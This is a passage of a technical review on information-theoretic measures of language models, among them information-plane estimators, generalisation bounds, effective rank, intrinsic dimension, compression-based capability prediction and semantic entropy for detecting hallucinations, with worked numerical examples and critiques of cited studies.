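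Much of the disagreement is about estimation. According to TU Berlin's teaching text *The Information Bottleneck*, different estimators give qualitatively different results, and the choice of estimator matters as much as the network's architecture when interpreting an information plane. In *REMEDI*, Nilsson, Samaddar and colleagues (2024) note that standard density-based estimators converge to the true value with enough data but fail in moderately high dimensions. A layer of a language model has thousands of dimensions.

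Newer methods depend on different choices. *MIST* (2025) trains a network to estimate mutual information from artificial data sets whose true value is known. It runs a thousand to ten thousand times faster than other neural estimators, but its behaviour depends largely on the researchers' choice of artificial data. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) converts a language model's activations into a small set of learned codes and states that the estimates depend on the coding as well as on the activations.

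### Information in the weights, and bounds on the gap

There is a proved link between information and generalisation, but it concerns a different quantity. Xu and Raginsky (2017) considered I(S;W), the mutual information between the training set S and the learned weights W. For a loss between 0 and 1 and n training examples, the average generalisation gap is at most

√(I(S;W) / 2n)

If the weights did not depend on the training set, the training examples would be equivalent to new ones and the average gap would be 0. For weights fixed in advance, the average loss on n examples varies around its true value by at most about 1/(2√n). Training can select weights whose average loss on S happens to be below its true value, but the amount of information the weights contain about S limits how large the resulting gap can be.

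With 50,000 examples, guaranteeing an average gap of at most 5 percentage points requires I(S;W) to be at most 250 nats, or just 0.005 nats per example. Nobody can measure I(S;W) for a large network, and Andreeva and colleagues met the same obstacle in their bounds for training paths.

The limit becomes computable if the data can reach the final model only through a narrow channel. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) builds such a channel for AI agents that develop machine-learning models. One agent explores strategies using validation data, a second summarizes the best one in a short message, and a third rebuilds the model from only that message and the training set. A message of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 230 nats. With 10,000 validation examples, the formula limits the average difference between validation loss and true loss to 10.7 percentage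 points. This limit assumes that the language model behind the agents hasn't already learned from the validation data.

Kawaguchi and colleagues (2023) returned to representations and proved a bound that contains the original bottleneck quantity. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

gap ≲ √((I(X;Z|Y) + I(S;V) + 1) / n)

I(X;Z|Y) is the information that Z holds about the input beyond what the label already gives, and V stands for the weights of the layers that compute Z. The bound uses the representation's information directly, not as an exponent of 2, so each bit affects it far less than the earlier argument suggested. In many of the experiments, the gap also correlated with unnecessary information in the hidden layers.

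They describe compression as one way to control the gap, but not a necessary one, which is compatible with Saxe and colleagues' finding that some networks generalised without it. Goldfeld and colleagues' objection still applies. If the network has no noise and keeps every input distinct, I(X;Z|Y) equals all the uncertainty about the input that remains once Y is known, and the bound is barely informative.

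### An estimator for large models

Binning each unit separately would take too much memory for a large language model. Conklin and colleagues use a method introduced in Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). The method needs one pass through the model, without having to store the activations.

For each layer, they scale every token's activation z to length 1 and draw 100 random reference points w₁ to w₁₀₀ on the sphere of that radius. They then assign z to all the points at once, with more weight on those in a similar direction:

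pᵢ = exp(cos(z, wᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(z, wⱼ)/ε)

The hundred values add up to 1. Averaging them over all the tokens in the sample gives one distribution for the layer, and dividing its entropy by log 100 scales it to between 0 and 1. To get the mutual information with X, they compute the same entropy separately for the tokens that share each value of X. They then average these entropies, weighting each by how common its value is, and subtract the average from the entropy over all tokens. The figure for the whole model is the mean over its layers.

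The parameter ε controls how sharply the assignment favours the nearest points. It has to shrink as the dimension d grows, because random directions in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so their cosines are all close to 0. Conklin and colleagues set it to roughly 1/√(2d log 100). The largest model they followed through training has 5,120 dimensions, which makes ε about 0.0046, while a typical cosine is about 0.014.

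In a simplified case with two reference points and two equally common tokens, one token's activations always get weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the other's always get 0.1 and 0.9. The overall distribution is even, with an entropy of 1 bit, and each token's own distribution has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits, the same as for the noisy bit in the first section. The true information is 1 bit, because the two tokens' activations are perfectly distinguishable. The estimate is lower because the soft assignment acts as added noise, which also keeps the estimate finite and lets it fall. The method measures how well the directions of the activations separate at the scale set by ε.

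Unlike mutual information, the estimate also depends on geometry. Adding the same vector to every activation in a layer loses no information, since subtracting it recovers the originals, but it changes the angles and therefore the estimate. The method ignores the length of the activations, which Conklin and colleagues justify by citing work in which length mostly reflects word frequency.

The paper acknowledges these limits and claims only to estimate a value for a fixed sample of text that allows comparisons between models, not the model's true entropy. The highest complexity any of the finished models reached for single tokens was 0.15, or about 1 bit out of a maximum of log₂ 100 (6.6 bits). Identifying a token in ordinary text takes around ten bits.

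### Backing off to short contexts

For a language model, the input is all the text so far and the target is all the text still to come. The target includes more than the next token because, during training, gradients from every later prediction can flow back through the current token's activation. Most long passages occur only once, so it is impossible to collect activations that share a passage.

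Conklin and colleagues therefore back off to short contexts, as older statistical language models did. They let X be only the current token, or the last two, three or four tokens, and use the same width for Y. These short sequences only label the activations, which the model still computes from up to 512 tokens. Most of the estimates use 10,000 samples from C4, a large collection of web pages. The four-token estimates are unreliable because many four-token sequences are rare.

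Subtracting the estimate for one width from the estimate for the next gives the information that the extra token adds. Most of the information in the models was about the last four tokens. In the smallest model, a larger share was about the current token and a smaller share was about the context than in the larger models.

### Two phases in OLMo2

To follow training, Conklin and colleagues used OLMo2, a family of language models whose developers publish checkpoints from throughout the process. As predicted, the 7-billion-parameter model's expressivity rose first, and then its complexity fell, with the change occurring as the training loss began to level off. The model kept its expressivity while losing complexity when the labels were single tokens, but it lost both when they were three or four tokens long, perhaps because preceding and following text come from the same source and are hard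 to compress separately.

The 32-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the fitting phase but then oscillated and drifted slowly away from the bound. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity. The 1.7-billion-parameter model in SmolLM2, another open family, also failed to approach the bound, which fits this explanation.

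The older Pythia models show the opposite pattern. The 1.4-billion-parameter model compressed, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding at the end of training. Conklin and colleagues note that the Pythia models saw only about 7.5% as much text as the smallest OLMo2 model, and argue that the 1.4-billion model therefore had less to compress and the 6.9-billion model was undertrained. That may be right, but an explanation that combines model size with the amount of data, and that the researchers adjusted after seeing the results, can fit almost any pattern in so few models. Training models of several sizes on several amounts of the same data would test it.

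The two phases in the 7-billion-parameter model also appeared with 50 reference points instead of 100, and with two other sources of text. These checks show that the pattern is stable under this estimator, but not that another estimator would find it. Yu (2025), in *Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization*, used a different measure, matrix-based entropy, and found that the model repeatedly alternated between memorising and compressing during pretraining, whereas Conklin and colleagues describe one long compression phase. *What do your logits know?* (2026) gives a reason to expect limited compression in transformers. Their residual connections add each layer's output to its input, which helps preserve earlier information, and other studies have found very rich information in late layers.

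Even a confirmed compression phase would not support the original theory of generalisation, because developers often train large language models on each text only once. The training loss is then close to the loss on new text, which leaves little gap between the two to explain. Conklin and colleagues are in effect testing a newer claim, that better-compressed models are more capable.

### How close is close to optimal?

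They measure compression by the ratio of expressivity to complexity, I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z), which they call optimality. A model with a ratio of 1 lies on the diagonal of the information plane, and they report that models from six families cluster near this line. But the diagonal is the true frontier only in special cases, such as the odd and even numbers, where the input determines the target.

For the noisy bit, keeping X exactly takes 1 bit and gives only 0.53 bits about the corrupted copy Y. Blurring Z improves the ratio slightly, but no representation can exceed 0.64. A perfectly compressed representation would score between 0.53 and 0.64, and the shortfall from 1 would reflect only the noise in the data. Language is noisy in this sense, since no context fully determines what follows. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the diagonal is looser than the true frontier. They could compute the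 true frontier only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, and they used the result to check where the diagonal ends, but not its slope.

Backing off creates a further difficulty, because the diagonal is no longer a limit when the labels are short. Z cannot hold more information about Y than about X if Z depends only on X. But if X is only the current token, Z also depends on earlier tokens, which help to predict the next one. A layer that retained little information about the current token but predicted the next one well would have a ratio well above 1.

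Rare sequences distort the ratio in the other direction, pushing it toward 1. If every four-token sequence in a sample occurred exactly once, each label would pick out a single activation, whether it described the text before or after. The two estimates would then be identical, and the ratio would be 1 for any network, trained or not. Real samples are less extreme, but the effect grows with the width of the context, and Conklin and colleagues find that wider contexts put models closer to the bound. Scoring an untrained network on the same sample would show how much of that closeness comes from rare sequences.

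This weakens the claim that language models learn an "optimal" compression, but the ratio can still be useful for comparing models on the same text. Sparse counts alone wouldn't explain why the ratio changes from one checkpoint to the next.

### Forty-seven models

Conklin and colleagues compared four quantities with capability in 47 open-weight models from six families. They averaged each model's results on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following, and computed the rank correlation between this average and each quantity. The first three quantities use single tokens from C4 as labels.

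| Quantity | Rank correlation with benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;Z) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(Y;Z) | 0.08 |
| Their ratio | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The expressivity figure is not significantly different from zero, but the others are. The ratio is measured on C4 text, which is unrelated to the benchmarks, so it doesn't benefit from being measured on the test questions. The ranking by ratio accounts for about 27% of the variation in the ranking by score.

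This could also have a simpler explanation than optimal compression, which is that better models make more use of context. Low complexity at the level of single tokens means that a token's activation depends less on which token it is, and so probably more on the words around it. Conklin and colleagues found that as benchmark scores rise, the share of information about the preceding tokens rises and the share about the current token falls.

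Model size is an obvious confounder, especially since the larger OLMo2 models also compressed better. Conklin and colleagues print partial correlations that control for the number of parameters above their plots, but their text bases its argument on the uncontrolled correlations in the table. Controlling for size could change these a lot. If size correlated at 0.6 with both the ratio and the scores, the 0.52 correlation would drop to 0.25, while the 0.76 correlation for preference information would drop only to about 0.63. Release date and the amount of training data would still be possible confounders.

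The 47 models are also not independent, because models in the same family share much of their training data and design, and often a tokeniser, which directly affects token-level estimates. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio's correlation would be about 0.27 to 0.70 if all 47 were independent, but about 0.10 to 0.78 if they provided only as much evidence as 20 independent models. Fitting a rule on five families and testing it on the sixth would be more convincing. No independent group appears to have repeated the analysis yet.

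Preference information, the strongest predictor, is the only one of the four measures that needs human labels. Raters saw pairs of responses to the same prompt and preferred one of each pair. Conklin and colleagues label each activation by whether it comes from a preferred or rejected response, and estimate the mutual information between the activations and that label. The raters often preferred the more correct or relevant response, so a model whose activations separate the two kinds probably distinguishes good answers from bad ones, which is close to what the benchmarks test.

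The ratio has no clear link with IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys precise instructions about things like length and format (a correlation of 0.07). Preference information predicts IFEval scores better, with a correlation of 0.39. In *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin describes the training that follows pretraining as a change of target, from the next token to the response people prefer. The measurements support this for Llama and Gemma 3, where this training raised preference information, but not for earlier versions of Gemma.

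Conklin and colleagues suggest using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, because estimating it takes less computation than running a set of benchmarks. They have not yet tried this. The ratio for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo2 model drifted away from 1 late in training, so the rule would have stopped training too early if the model's predictions were still improving at that point.

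## Entropy and dimension of a layer's representations

The estimates in the previous section depend on the labels that researchers attach to the activations. Effective rank and intrinsic dimension need no labels and take less compute. Effective rank measures how many directions a layer's activations spread out in, and intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe them locally.

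### Effective rank

The calculation starts from the covariance matrix of a set of activations. Each eigenvalue of this matrix is the variance along one principal direction. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum makes them add up to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities and compute their entropy:

H = −Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ

This is matrix-based entropy, and the effective rank is e^H. Suppose a layer has four units. If the normalised eigenvalues are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, the entropy is ln 2 and the effective rank is 2. If they are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 and the effective rank is about 2.6, although the activations vary in all four directions.

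Matrix-based entropy measures how spread out the activations are, not how much information they carry. Multiplying one unit's output by 1,000 loses no information, but it can reduce the effective rank to nearly 1.

Papers also compute it differently, so their numbers are often not comparable. *Predict and Reconstruct* (2026) uses the singular values of the centred activation matrix, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Taking square roots makes the values more even, so the second example gives 3.6 instead of 2.6. This contradicts a theorem in *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which states that the singular-value version is never larger than the eigenvalue version. The proof assumes that the singular values and their squares both add up to 1, which is possible only if just one singular value is non-zero.

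The effective rank can't exceed the number of activations, so longer prompts tend to raise it. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by dividing by the maximum possible value.

### The two nearest neighbours

Points on a circle have an effective rank of 2 but an intrinsic dimension of 1, because one angle locates each point. TwoNN, a common estimator of intrinsic dimension, uses only the distances r₁ and r₂ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

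As in Robinson and colleagues' test of token embeddings, the number of evenly spread points within a distance r grows as rᵈ. The chance that the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first is therefore 2⁻ᵈ, which is a half on a line, a quarter on a surface and about one in a thousand in ten dimensions. With μ = r₂/r₁ for each of N points, the best-fitting dimension is

d = N / Σ ln μᵢ

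The estimated dimension is about 5 if the second neighbour is typically 22% further away than the first, and about 20 if it is only 5% further away.

The estimated dimension depends on the scale at which it is measured. A long strip of paper looks two-dimensional when neighbouring data points are much closer together than the strip's width, and one-dimensional when they are much further apart. More data shows finer structure, but in 20 dimensions, halving the distance between neighbours takes about a million times as many points. Researchers therefore repeat the calculation on random subsamples and trust an estimate more if it hardly changes.

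### Image networks widen, then narrow

In *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) applied TwoNN to 14 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used 500 images from each of seven categories and averaged the seven estimates. In most networks, the estimated dimension rose to between 100 and 120 in the first 20% to 40% of the layers, then fell steadily. These peak estimates are probably too low, because TwoNN underestimates dimensions above about 20.

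Ansuini and colleagues then estimated the dimension of the last hidden layer from about 2,000 training images of all categories. It ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to 25 for AlexNet, and networks with a lower dimension made fewer errors on new images (a correlation of 0.94). Among the five ResNets the correlation was 0.99, but deeper ResNets were also more accurate, so counting layers would have ranked them by accuracy just as well. They did not control for depth or size.

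Their experiments with random labels are less open to this objection. They trained the same small network on handwritten digits with either the correct labels or shuffled ones, which it could only memorise. With shuffled labels, the network fitted the training set perfectly, but the dimension grew in the later layers instead of shrinking. At least in this extreme case, the dimension revealed memorisation without a test set.

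The early rise may come from the network discarding irrelevant variation. When Ansuini and colleagues changed the brightness of each digit image by a large random amount, the estimated dimension of the input fell from about 13 to 3, because brightness dominated the distances between images. A network trained on these images still reached about 98% accuracy, and the dimension of its representations rose before falling, whereas it had not risen without the brightness changes.

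### The middle phase in language models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) studied five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters. They represented each 20-token passage as a point, given by its last token's activation, and used 10,000 passages at a time. They estimated the points' intrinsic dimension with Gride, which extends TwoNN to more distant neighbours.

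The estimated dimension of the representations peaked in all five models. The peak spanned about layer 6 or 7 to layer 20 of 32 in most models, and layers 17 to 23 in OPT-6.7B. Even at the peak, the estimated dimension was far below the activations' 4,096 dimensions. The peak was much lower for shuffled text and absent in untrained models, so it reflects something the models learned about language.

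Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer to see what information it contained. Around the peak, sentence length became harder to recover, while accuracy on grammar and meaning reached or approached its maximum. Classifiers for film-review sentiment and toxic comments also reached their maximum accuracy there.

To test the link with capability, Cheng and colleagues compared the peak's height and position with surprisal, the model's average loss per token, over 15 combinations of model and text collection. Surprisal tended to be lower when the peak was higher, but the rank correlation of −0.46 was not significant (p = 0.09). Surprisal was also lower when the peak came earlier, and this correlation was stronger and significant (0.65, p = 0.01). But the 15 points come from only five models, and with five independent points, a rank correlation would have to be perfect to be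 significant at the 5% level.

### What the estimators pick up

The rise in dimension conflicts with the theorem that a Lipschitz map, which can increase the distance between two points by at most a fixed factor, never raises the true dimension. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) point out in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that almost all network layers are Lipschitz. In a language model the true dimension is always 0, because there are only finitely many token sequences of a given length.

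The estimates must therefore reflect something else. Schulte and Rügamer found that in the early layers of three language models, the distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts. Suppose every point's two nearest neighbours are at distances 1.0 and 1.2. The ratio of 1.2 gives an estimated dimension of 5.5. If both distances grow by 3, the ratio falls to 1.05 and the estimate rises to 20.5.

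They also found that matrix-based entropy, computed across prompts, rose and fell with depth much as the dimension estimates did. They suggest that both measures show how evenly the variance is spread over directions. This is plausible, but Ansuini and colleagues had found that a linear measure, the number of principal components needed for 90% of the variance, had a similar profile in trained and untrained networks, while the TwoNN profiles differed.

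The theorem undermines the claim that a network first adds dimensions to its representation and then removes them, but the estimates can still predict accuracy.

### Middle layers as representations

People often use a language model's activations, usually from the last layer, to search, sort or compare texts. Skean and colleagues tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks, including classification, clustering and judging sentence similarity. On nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. The best layer was often about halfway through the network.

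Choosing the best of many layers after seeing the scores exaggerates the gain somewhat. The last layer may also still be good at predicting the next token, which is its purpose. Cheng and colleagues found that classifiers stayed accurate after the middle layers, so the later layers probably still contain most of the information. But clustering and similarity tasks depend directly on the distances between activations, which can become less useful even if the information remains.

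Skean and colleagues measured entropy among the tokens of a single prompt and found a marked dip in the middle layers of Pythia, a family of models that predict text from left to right. The dip was deeper in larger models and deepened during training. Across the layers of Pythia-410M, lower entropy was associated with better task scores.

But the dip in entropy can't fully explain why middle layers do well. The middle layers of BERT, which reads text in both directions, also beat its last layer, although its entropy hardly dips. Four vision transformers improved all the way to their last layers, while AIM, which predicts image patches in order, had the dip and did best in its middle layers.

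Lower entropy is not always better either. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had extra training on mathematics and worked reasoning, kept higher entropy than Qwen 2.5. Skean and colleagues interpret this as keeping more context for reasoning, and Pythia's low entropy as filtering out noise. Both explanations may be right, but nobody could tell from a new model's entropy alone which one applied.

### Ranking models with Diff-eRank

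In *Diff-eRank*, Wei, Tan and colleagues (2024) proposed using effective rank to evaluate whole models. They compute the matrix-based entropy of the last layer's token activations for each prompt, average it over the prompts and exponentiate the average. Diff-eRank is this value for an untrained copy of the model minus the value for the trained model, so a higher score means that training reduced the effective rank more.

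On a collection of instructions and reference texts, the score rose with size in the OPT family, but only in the last layer:

| Layer | 125M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 73.1 | 73.0 | 66.9 | 49.2 | 41.8 |
| Middle | 87.8 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 66.6 | 73.9 |
| Last | 54.4 | 76.4 | 83.0 | 89.6 | 89.8 |

Wei and colleagues choose the last layer because it combines the processing of all the earlier ones. That is reasonable, but if they had chosen the first layer, they would have concluded that larger models reduce the rank less.

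The paper reports matching trends but no correlation coefficients, though these can be calculated from its tables. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, Diff-eRank puts the five OPT models in the same order as their accuracy, and so does the number of parameters. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, the rank correlation with accuracy is 0.9 for Diff-eRank, 0.7 for the number of parameters and 0.6 for the reduction in loss. This only slightly favours Diff-eRank, because the whole difference comes from the order of the three largest models, whose accuracies are within one percentage point of each other.

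Comparisons between families are harder. Diff-eRank is between 114.8 and 119.4 for the four OpenELM models and between 42.5 and 77.8 for the seven Cerebras-GPT models. It therefore ranks the smallest OpenELM model, which has an average accuracy of 61.8% on two benchmarks, above the largest Cerebras-GPT model, which has 70.6%. Across all 11 models, Diff-eRank has a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy, compared with 0.88 for the reduction in loss and 0.78 for size. But the OpenELM model is more accurate in 22 of the 28 pairs with one model from each family, so any measure that is higher for every OpenELM model would order those pairs equally well.

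Later work suggests that intrinsic dimension is unlikely to provide a general ranking of models. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peak dimensions of about 19 to 22 in all six models studied, although their layer widths ranged from 768 to 2,048. *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) finds that better Llama models had a lower dimension in the last layer, but describes the measure as only a weak proxy for generalisation.

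### Is high or low better?

Whether dimension rises or falls depends partly on the layer. In one of Ansuini and colleagues' image classifiers, training raised the dimension of the middle layers and lowered that of the last hidden layer. A classifier has to separate many features before it can discard those that don't affect the label. The high middle peak in Cheng and colleagues' language models and the low final dimension in the Llama models fit the same pattern.

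The measurement also depends on which points are included. If the tokens within each of 100 prompts point in nearly the same direction, and each prompt's direction is perpendicular to the others, the effective rank is close to 1 within a prompt and close to 100 across the prompts. Skean and colleagues could therefore find a dip in entropy among the tokens within a prompt at depths where Schulte and Rügamer found high entropy among the last tokens of different prompts.

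High dimension may be a by-product of good features rather than the reason they are useful. *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models* (2026) tested this by using models' layers to predict people's brain responses to language. The layers that predicted these responses best had high dimension, but random features of similar dimension predicted them less well. Raising the dimension of a model's representations for its own sake would therefore probably not help.

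### Compared with size and loss

None of these studies shows that effective rank or dimension predicts a language model's benchmark scores once size and loss are known. Loss is a hard baseline to beat because, like effective rank, it can be computed from unlabeled text, and one pass through the model gives both the loss and the activations. Effective rank could still help where losses are hard to compare, such as between models with different tokenizers, but the tokenizer also affects effective rank.

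The measures could be more useful for image classifiers, because computing the loss on new images requires labels. Researchers would still need to show that dimension predicts accuracy among networks of the same depth and size.

Fewer studies have examined the link to reliability. Ansuini and colleagues cite earlier work that linked low dimension around individual inputs to greater robustness to adversarial attacks, and Cheng and colleagues cite a study that used a similar local dimension to judge whether a language model's answers were true. These results concern the neighbourhood of a single input, so they don't establish that a model with a lower average dimension is more reliable.

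## Compression and uncertainty measured from a model's outputs

So far, effective rank and intrinsic dimension have not predicted a model's benchmark scores better than its loss does. The loss is also an information-theoretic measure, because it gives the number of bits needed to store a text when the model is used to compress it. Computing it requires only the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Researchers also use these probabilities, or answers sampled from them, to estimate how uncertain a model is and therefore whether its answer is likely to be false.

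### From predictions to a compressed file

Arithmetic coding uses a model's next-token probabilities to compress text. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1, divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities, and keeps the part that belongs to the actual token. It then divides that part among the possible second tokens in the same way, and so on to the end of the text. The width of the final interval is the product of the actual tokens' probabilities, and writing a number inside it takes about −log₂(width) bits.

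If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final interval has a width of 1/64 and the code takes about 6 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the text exactly. The code's length is the sum of −log₂ p over the tokens, which is the training loss in different units. *Ranking LLMs by compression* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that researchers can therefore calculate this length without compressing anything.

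Tokenisers cut text into pieces of different lengths, so losses per token aren't comparable between models. Bits per character are:

bits per character = (loss per token in nats / ln 2) / characters per token

A loss of 2 nats per token is 2.89 bits per token, or about 0.72 bits per character if tokens average 4 characters. Adjusting for token length can change which model looks better. On one mixed collection of text, *Information Capacity* (Yuan, Shao and Li, 2025) reports a loss of 2.82 bits per token for Llama-3.1-8B and 2.87 for Qwen3-8B. But Qwen's tokens were longer, averaging 33.80 bits of uncompressed text compared with Llama's 32.84, so Qwen would compress the text to 8.49% of its original size and Llama to 8.59%.

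For comparison, *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 2.58 bits per byte on Wikipedia for gzip, an ordinary compression program, and 0.85 for compressors based on transformers. (An English character usually takes one byte.)

### A nearly straight line

The idea of measuring intelligence by compression is older than language models. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it from Claude Shannon's 1948 information theory to the Hutter Prize, a Wikipedia compression contest that began in 2006. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 31 models and 12 benchmarks.

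They matched each of three abilities with a type of text: web pages for knowledge and common sense, mostly Python code for programming, and mathematics papers for mathematical reasoning. They used the most recent text available to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it, and gave every model the same context of 1,900 tokens. Bits per character correlated at about −0.95 with the average benchmark score for each ability and at −0.93 overall. A straight line predicted the overall score with a typical error of 3.1 percentage points.

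The overall figure rests on at most 19 of the 31 models, because the other twelve specialise in code or mathematics and Huang and colleagues tested them only in their own field. If the 19 were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.97 to −0.82, but seven of them are Llama models.

The correlation also depends on which text is compressed. Compression of web pages correlated much more weakly with mathematics scores, as did compression of code with knowledge scores. For MMLU, which draws on examinations and textbooks, the correlation was −0.890 with web pages and −0.930 with textbooks. A few million characters were enough for a stable result.

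Huang and colleagues left three Qwen models out of the mathematics fit because a separate test suggested they had trained on two of the benchmarks, including the test questions of one. All three scored higher than their compression predicted. Compression has a practical advantage as a measure because it can be measured on fresh text, which is harder to prepare for than a published benchmark.

The code length leaves out the model, which the decoder also needs. Huang and colleagues argue that the model's size becomes negligible when the text is long enough. But a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and their largest text has 131 million characters. Counting the model would reverse the ranking on texts of this size, so bits per character is best understood as a measure of prediction.

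### Newer and post-trained models

*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) repeated the programming test on newer code models and found no clear correlation. One cause was that models trained only to predict text often gave answers in a format the scoring software could not read. On one benchmark, the software extracted nothing from 136 of StarCoder2-3B's answers.

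Xuyang and colleagues briefly fine-tuned every model on 4,995 examples in the benchmarks' format, which cut StarCoder2-3B's empty answers to one. They also tested more programming languages and tasks. Bits per character then had a correlation of −0.956 with the logarithm of the combined score. In a straight-line fit to the logarithm, equal drops in bits per character multiply the score by the same factor, so if one drop raises a score from 20% to 30%, the next raises it to 45%. This pattern can't continue up to 100%, and Xuyang and colleagues chose the logarithm after comparing both fits on the same models.

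The fit was worse for individual tasks and poor for the database language SQL. Xuyang and colleagues acknowledge that bits per character can't yet accurately estimate a model's programming score.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, causes a bigger problem. Yuan and colleagues found that it makes models worse at predicting ordinary text, and that recent methods using a lot of reinforcement learning have a larger effect. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers, so it can improve benchmark scores while compression gets worse. Huang and colleagues avoided the problem by testing only base models, and Yuan and colleagues tested mostly base models. But the developers of some influential models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss, have not released the base versions.

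Even among base models, benchmark scores can change while compression stays almost the same. The developers of Seed-OSS-36B released one version with synthetic instruction data in its pretraining and one without. The data improved some benchmark scores, but Yuan and colleagues' compression measure was almost identical for the two versions (0.17633 without the data and 0.17628 with it).

That measure, information capacity, subtracts a fixed offset from the bits a model saves per token, then divides the result by the logarithm of the computation per token. Among open models that use 7 to 12 billion parameters per token, it correlated with benchmark scores in the matching language or field. But it depends mainly on the tokeniser, since its correlation with average token length was above 0.98. GLM-4-9B gets a higher value than Qwen3-8B (0.229 compared with 0.205) because its tokens are longer,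 although it compresses the text slightly worse and uses more computation per token. These results therefore don't test whether bits per character still tracks capability.

Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, held model size constant. They trained 50 versions of a 1-billion-parameter model with different objectives and data, fine-tuned them all on the same tasks, and compared every pair. The model with lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss per token) performed better after fine-tuning in only 33% to 38% of pairs, depending on the task, which is worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

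Differences in training objective probably explain part of this. Some versions had learned to fill in missing passages instead of predicting the next token, so ordinary perplexity put them at a disadvantage. When Zeng and colleagues computed perplexity on missing passages, it identified the better model in 61% to 70% of cases. A short test with a few worked examples in the prompt was more accurate on two of the three kinds of task, at up to 77%.

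Two smaller results also show the limits of perplexity. In *Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (2026), large differences in perplexity between pretrained models mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. *zip2zip++* (2026) describes a method that shortens a model's input by merging tokens, and reports that the variant with the best perplexity did worst on reasoning.

### Uncertainty as the context grows

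The loss depends on the token that actually comes next. Shim (2025), in *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, instead measures how spread out a model's predictions are, whether or not they are right. For each context length k, Shim takes 1,000 overlapping passages from a book and computes the average entropy hₖ of the model's next-token predictions. Averaging the 1,000 predictions into one distribution and taking its entropy gives Hₖ, which is at least as large. The uncertainty index is

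uₖ = hₖ / Hₖ

After three tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, Llama 3.3 70B had an average uncertainty of 11.6 bits out of 13.4, so u₃ was 0.87. After 600 tokens, its average uncertainty was 0.12 bits out of 7.7, so the index was about 0.02. The table gives the index at 3 and 600 tokens for all three models and books.

| Model | *Alice* | *Ulysses* | Kant's *Critique of Judgement* |
|---|---|---|---|
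| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.87 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.03 | 0.86 → 0.19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.57 → 0.17 | 0.56 → 0.38 | 0.58 → 0.35 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.62 → 0.07 | 0.59 → 0.40 | 0.62 → 0.39 |

Shim summarises each curve as u₃(1 − u₆₀₀), which is high when a model starts out uncertain and ends up certain. The largest model scores highest on every book. But three models of different sizes and families can't establish a link between this score and capability, and Shim's experiments don't compare the scores with benchmark results.

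Memorisation also raises the score. Shim attributes Llama's near-certainty on *Alice* to its having seen the book in training, yet all three models score highest on *Alice*. By the same reasoning, Llama probably memorised much of *Ulysses* too, although Shim describes it as a difficult text. The high value at three tokens may also be a quirk, since 11.6 bits is the entropy of an even choice among about 3,100 tokens. The curve seems more useful for finding texts that a model has memorised, so researchers can avoid testing on them.

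### Semantic entropy

A model can word the same answer in many ways, so uncertainty about the wording is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in *Nature* in 2024, measures uncertainty about meaning. Researchers ask the model the same question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and compute the entropy across the groups.

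Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. "She was born in Vienna" implies "She was born in Austria", but not the reverse, so these go into separate groups. A second language model usually judges whether the answers imply each other. According to *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), each new answer need only be compared with one member of each existing group.

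If Cᵢ is the number of answers in group i and K is the total, the formula in *HalluScan* (2026) is

H = −Σ (Cᵢ/K) ln(Cᵢ/K)

If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, their entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.3 − 0.1 ln 0.1, or about 0.90 nats. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 2.30 if they all differ. Some versions of the measure, such as the one in *OpenHalDet* (2026), weight each answer by the probability the model gave it instead of counting all answers equally.

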